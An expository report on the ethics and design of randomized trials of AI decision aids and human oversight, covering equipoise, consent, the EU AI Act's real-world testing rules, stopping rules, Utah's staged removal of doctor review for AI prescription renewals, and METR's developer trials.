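Planted permission requests harm nobody, but most oversight trials affect real patients, defendants or customers, some of whom may do worse than they would have without the trial. Whether that is acceptable depends on which the researchers withhold, the AI or the human check.

| What the trial does | Who may lose | What could justify it |
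|---|---|---|
| Withholds the AI from a control arm | People in the control arm, if the AI helps | Real uncertainty about whether the AI helps |
| Makes some sites wait for the AI | People at the last sites, if the AI helps | The same uncertainty, or a shortage that would make some sites wait anyway |
| Lets the AI decide without a human check | People harmed by errors that an overseer would have caught | Evidence that such errors are rare, and a way to undo them in time |

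### Equipoise

*Equipoise* is real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better. While it lasts, random assignment gives nobody a treatment that experts know to be worse. One person's confidence doesn't end equipoise. The Dane County commissioner was confident in the bail scores, but the trial found no significant effect on offending.

Equipoise can end for one outcome and continue for another. In Kenya, AI Consult's effect on officers' notes is fairly clear, but its effect on patients' health is not. Another trial with a control arm would therefore still be defensible, as long as it measured health and was large enough to settle the question. If a trial is too small to detect a plausible benefit, people go without the AI and researchers learn little.

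An AI-alone arm needs its own justification. Evidence that an AI helps people doesn't show that it can work without them, and experts may be unsure whether it helps while being fairly certain that it can't work alone. Few doctors, for example, would accept an arm in which a language model treated feverish infants with nobody able to overrule it.

### Does it help that everyone gets the AI in the end?

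A stepped-wedge rollout can withhold the AI from as many cases as a parallel trial does, although its usual ethical defence is that every site eventually gets the AI. With four sites and five periods, a stepped rollout leaves 10 of the 20 site-periods without the AI, and so does a parallel trial with two sites in each arm. If each site handles 1,000 cases per period and the AI would prevent two errors per 100 cases, 200 errors that the AI would have prevented occur under either design. The stepped rollout shares the waiting more evenly among sites, but this doesn't help a patient who needed the AI in the first month.

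The defence also depends on the AI being worth having. If experts already know that it is, researchers need a reason for the delay other than wanting a comparison, such as having too few staff to install the system everywhere at once. If experts don't know, it is premature to promise the AI to every site. Dane County similarly adopted the bail scores for everyone before the interim report came out.

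Defenders of stepped rollouts can reply to this dilemma that the health service, not the researchers, often decides to install a system. It does so on incomplete evidence, as with most of its equipment, and researchers only ask it to randomize the order. Nobody then waits longer, on average, than they would have without the trial, and drawing lots is a fair way to share a scarce installation team. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (2012), the main international guidance on trials that assign groups, gives this reply some support. It recommends that people in the control arm not lose effective care they would have had without the trial.

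This is a good reply when it is true, and a health service can check it by writing down how fast it would install the AI without the study. The reply fails if researchers slow the rollout to collect more data, or if managers would have waited for evidence had the researchers not offered a trial. It also doesn't justify continuing regardless of the results. If the first sites do worse with the AI, the remaining sites shouldn't switch just because they are scheduled to.

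The LuAna trial in Brazil meets this test fairly well. The health system could not install the tool everywhere at once, and delay does patients little harm while doctors see the tool's output only after making their decisions. In a trial of sepsis alerts, by contrast, a delay of one period could lead to deaths if the alerts work.

There is little formal guidance on when to withhold the AI or the human check. *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, a review of trials published from 2016 to 2022, warns that the stepped-wedge design raises complex ethical issues that existing guidance may not cover.

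### Who has to consent?

The 2012 Ottawa Statement has 15 recommendations in seven areas. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (2025) searched the literature for problems the Statement leaves open, to inform an update then in preparation.

Under the Ottawa Statement, people are research participants if they are the intended recipients of an intervention, or if researchers deliberately change their surroundings, interact with them to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about them. In a trial of oversight, that usually includes both overseers and decision subjects. The Kenyan researchers, for example, changed how clinical officers worked and telephoned patients to ask whether they had recovered. *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* argues that patients may also count as research subjects when an intervention affects them only indirectly. This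 matters for spillovers such as the one at Alibaba, where the AI agent seems to have improved service in chats it never handled.

Decision subjects need protection from bad decisions, while overseers need protection from the record of their mistakes, because a trial that measures catch rates produces a list of who missed what. Overseers may also find it hard to refuse a trial that their employer supports. Researchers can reduce both problems by collecting consent themselves and giving managers only group results. If researchers plan to insert errors, they can disclose this when they ask for consent, without saying where or when the errors will appear.

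Written consent works well when researchers assign individuals and can explain the arms to each one. It is harder when they assign a whole clinic, because a patient who refuses may have nowhere else to go. A consent form can also contaminate the trial by telling people in the control arm about the AI. *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* discusses how much researchers should disclose in that case. Another problem is that people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

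The Ottawa Statement lets an ethics committee waive consent if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults* (Volandes, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that received a waiver of consent, though it did not test AI. The trial covered 13,800 patients at 29 US cancer clinics. The clinics took turns, in random order, introducing videos for patients and training for clinicians on discussing care near the end of life. The ethics committee waived individual consent because the trial compared usual care with an enhanced version of it and carried minimal risk. The researchers put up flyers about the trial for patients in the clinics, and excluded the records of patients who had refused to let researchers use them.

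The waiver seems reasonable, but the word "enhanced" implied a benefit that the trial was meant to test. Across all the clinics, the share of patients with a recorded conversation about their wishes rose by 6.8 percentage points after adjustment. In one of the three health systems, it fell from 32.7% to 25.3%. That comparison is unadjusted and may reflect changes over time, so it doesn't show that the programme did harm. The fall is still a reason for an ethics committee to ask how bad the result could be if the new configuration turned out to be worse.

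AI advice that a clinician can ignore sometimes poses close to minimal risk. Letting an AI prescribe without a doctor's approval is much harder to describe as minimal risk, so waiving informed consent would rarely be appropriate.

Researchers usually need permission from the institution where a trial takes place, such as from a hospital director or a chief judge. But under the Ottawa Statement, such permission doesn't replace the consent of the people affected, so a court could not consent to a bail experiment on behalf of its defendants. Asking the defendants doesn't fully solve the problem, since a person in custody may doubt that refusing is safe.

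### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

European law has rules for testing high-risk AI on real people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the AI Act with the year's changes marked. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Article 60 allows a provider to run such a test outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled environment that an authority supervises. The national market surveillance authority must first approve the provider's testing plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The provider must also register the test, protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and have qualified people oversee the test. People must be able to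 reverse or disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

Article 61 requires consent. Before people take part, the provider must tell them the test's purpose, duration and possible inconveniences, their right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for the reversal of an AI decision. The provider must also document and date their consent and give them a copy. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test. Such a test must not affect the people involved negatively, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. There is no general waiver for minimal-risk tests, so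 a trial that relied on flyers instead of consent would not meet these rules.

Both articles already apply. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real world testing provision* says Article 60 took effect on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, but not the testing rules. However, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, they also postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems. It is therefore somewhat unclear how strictly authorities could enforce Article 60 before then.

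The amendments also widened the scope of real-world testing. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that Article 60 originally covered systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of AI in a further group of products that includes cars and aircraft.

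Under these rules, a trial could include an arm in which the AI decides first, but someone must be able to undo its decisions. This excludes a strict AI-alone arm with irreversible effects. The one-year limit is too short to observe many important effects, such as a gradual loss of skill. The rules also cover only providers testing a system before it goes on the market, so a hospital that wants to compare ways of supervising an AI it has already bought would have to follow the ordinary rules on research ethics and data protection instead.

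### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

Consent doesn't protect people from a danger that nobody knew about when the trial began. Many trials therefore have an independent monitoring board, whose members can see the results for each arm during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The researchers usually don't see these results, because they might treat the arms differently if they knew which was ahead. Volandes and colleagues had such a board even for a trial with minimal risk.

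A board needs a rule for when to stop a trial, because checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If two arms are equally good and the board tests for a difference five times, at even intervals and at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. A common remedy is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a $p$-value below 0.001. The board can require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, since continuing a harmful trial is usually worse than stopping a useful one early.

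Serious harms are often too rare for any comparison between arms. Suppose the true rate of serious harm is $p$ and none occurs in $n$ cases. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 250 cases without a serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases. A plan to remove the human check after a fixed number of good results should be based on this arithmetic and on how bad the harm would be.

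It also makes sense to start with decisions that someone can undo, because a later review protects people only if it comes before most of the damage. An agency could let an AI grant a benefit without human approval before it lets the AI refuse one, since a wrong payment is easier to correct than the harm to someone who misses rent after a wrong refusal. The order would differ for an agency that could never recover the money.

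### Utah withdraws doctors' review in stages

Utah is testing this approach on prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a company for a limited time. Under an agreement with Doctronic, an AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs after checking the patient's identity, symptoms, allergies and other medicines. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

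The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the human check on prescription renewals in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Patients must consent and can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

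The office has since tightened one of these terms. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before doctors stop reviewing that group's prescriptions in advance, and the office must approve the change. This was a substantial improvement, because under the original rule 250 renewals spread over about 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

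Two later pilots use the same stages with different numbers.

| Company and task | Reviewed before issue | Then reviewed afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of common drugs | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla: first prescriptions for acne creams and gels | 100 patients | 500 patients | Sample each week |

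The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of AI Policy, and the Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla's AI has the shortest period of advance review, even though it starts new treatments, which the office considers a greater responsibility. The short period may still be sensible, because the harm from an unsuitable acne cream is usually mild and stops when the patient stops using it.

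In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it, and argued that every renewal needs clinical judgment because a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The state refused, pointing out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a fair answer about the first stage, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance.

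### How good must the AI be before doctors step back?

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A numerical pass mark is better because it is harder to reinterpret once the results are known.

Legion's first two tests are demanding for their size. The first allows at most four disagreements. If doctors would disagree with 1% of the AI's decisions in the long run, the AI has an 89% chance of passing, but at 3% the chance falls to about 13%. The second test allows nine disagreements in 1,000, so an AI with a true disagreement rate of 1% would fail slightly more often than not.

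Doctronic's early results would not have passed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either the first doctor or a second one approved it. But the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so this method could only raise the rate. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of cases. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so the staged design at least prevented an automatic handover.

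The disagreements may not mean the AI was wrong. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If two doctors would disagree on about one renewal in eleven, an AI would be unlikely to reach 98% agreement unless its reviewers deferred to it, though Legion's narrower range of drugs may leave less room for disagreement. So a high agreement rate can come from a good AI or from careless reviewers, and a rule based on agreement alone rewards both. The doctors who supplied Doctronic's figures also worked for the company, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

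Planting errors among the AI's recommendations would help show whether doctors agree with it because it is good or because they review carelessly. If they catch nearly all the planted errors and still agree with 98% of the real recommendations, there is a strong case for removing advance review. If they miss most of the planted errors, their agreement is weak evidence that the AI is good. Missing them also suggests that the review wasn't protecting patients much, which is a reason to improve it before deciding whether to drop it.

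Sampling in the final stage can reveal a common problem but will often miss a rare one. Suppose the AI issues ten unsafe renewals in a month. A random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a 10% sample about a 35% chance. Reviewing more renewals for the riskier drugs and fewer for vitamins would make better use of the same hours.

The pilot also can't show whether patients are better off, because it has no control arm. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The main argument for the AI is that it could improve access to care. Most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors, and patients who wait too long for a renewal may run out of medicine, so their alternative to an unchecked AI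 may be no prescription.

The second stage could easily become a trial. The state could end advance review for a random half of the next 1,000 patients instead of for everyone. That would show how much sooner patients get their medicine without advance review and how many problems the doctors prevent. With 500 patients in each group, the trial would have about 80% power to detect a rise in the rate of some problem from 5% to 10%. Like the present design, it could not measure rare serious harms.

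### When people refuse the control arm

Utah's patients have to consent to an AI. Software developers have created the opposite problem by refusing to work without one.

From February to June 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including coding agents. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. As before, developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it.

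| Change in time per task with AI | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures, which suggest a change from slowdown to speedup, an unreliable guide to the real effect. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Better AI probably wasn't the only reason for the refusals, because METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

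Holding back tasks from a trial can substantially change the measured benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them take nine hours and 30 take four, so AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back 20 of the 30 tasks that suit AI best, the saving on the remaining tasks is only 16%. The random assignment still works for the tasks the developer submits, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's job.

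Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more serious problem because it makes the finished tasks in the two arms different. Suppose half of all tasks take five hours without AI and half take 20, and AI cuts the time for every task by a fifth. The average over all tasks is then 12.5 hours without AI and 10 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for the tasks they finish without it also falls to 10 hours, and the benefit of AI no longer appears in the data.

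METR lists other problems it considers less severe. Some developers chose different kinds of task now that they had agents, or produced work of different quality with and without AI. Those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, that its own estimates are likely a lower bound on the benefit, and that its data are very weak evidence of the size of the increase. This seems right, though nobody measured the benefit on the tasks that developers held back. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and METR's first trial showed that developers' own estimates of speedup can be quite unreliable. Even so, AI probably does help more on those tasks.

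### What this means for the timing of trials

Experts can be in equipoise while participants are not. In METR's trial, developers risked only some slow, tedious work, so withholding AI was easy to justify ethically, but they still refused to work without it. Their refusal doesn't prove that AI helps, but researchers can't force people to take part, so a trial can become impossible before anyone knows whether it does.

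Waiting also changes what the control arm measures. Once everyone has used an AI for a year, the control arm consists of people who have just lost it. Any loss of skill, as with the Polish endoscopists, would then make the AI look more useful than it is, and so would work habits that depend on it.

The best time to randomise is when an organisation first introduces an AI, before anyone depends on it. But an early trial tests inexperienced users and a version that the developer may soon replace. The organisation can partly solve this by agreeing at the start to keep a small, rotating control group in which each person goes without the AI for only a few weeks. It could also randomly assign new employees to start with or without the AI, since they have less to give up.

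If people already refuse to work without AI, METR suggests several alternatives:

| Alternative | What it solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people accept the control arm | Little information about long-term use |
| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Nobody can hold tasks back | The tasks may not resemble real work |
| Assigning developers instead of tasks | Developers have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
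| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | People who use AI more may differ in other ways |
| Questionnaires and studies of how people spend time | Cheap and quick | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Tests of the AI working alone | No human control arm | They don't measure what people add |

Paying more is worth trying first, because METR's pay cut may have caused part of the problem. Researchers could also draw tasks at random from a project's public list of open issues, so that developers can't choose which ones to submit. They would still need to account for tasks that developers abandon, for example by comparing how many tasks each arm finishes within a week.

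A trial of human oversight doesn't always need an arm without AI. If every developer keeps their coding agent, researchers can still randomly vary how much of its work a person must review, whether the review comes before or after the code goes into use, and who does the review. People who would refuse to give up the AI may be willing to give up some of the checking. Such a trial can show what the human check contributes, but not whether people with AI do better than people alone.
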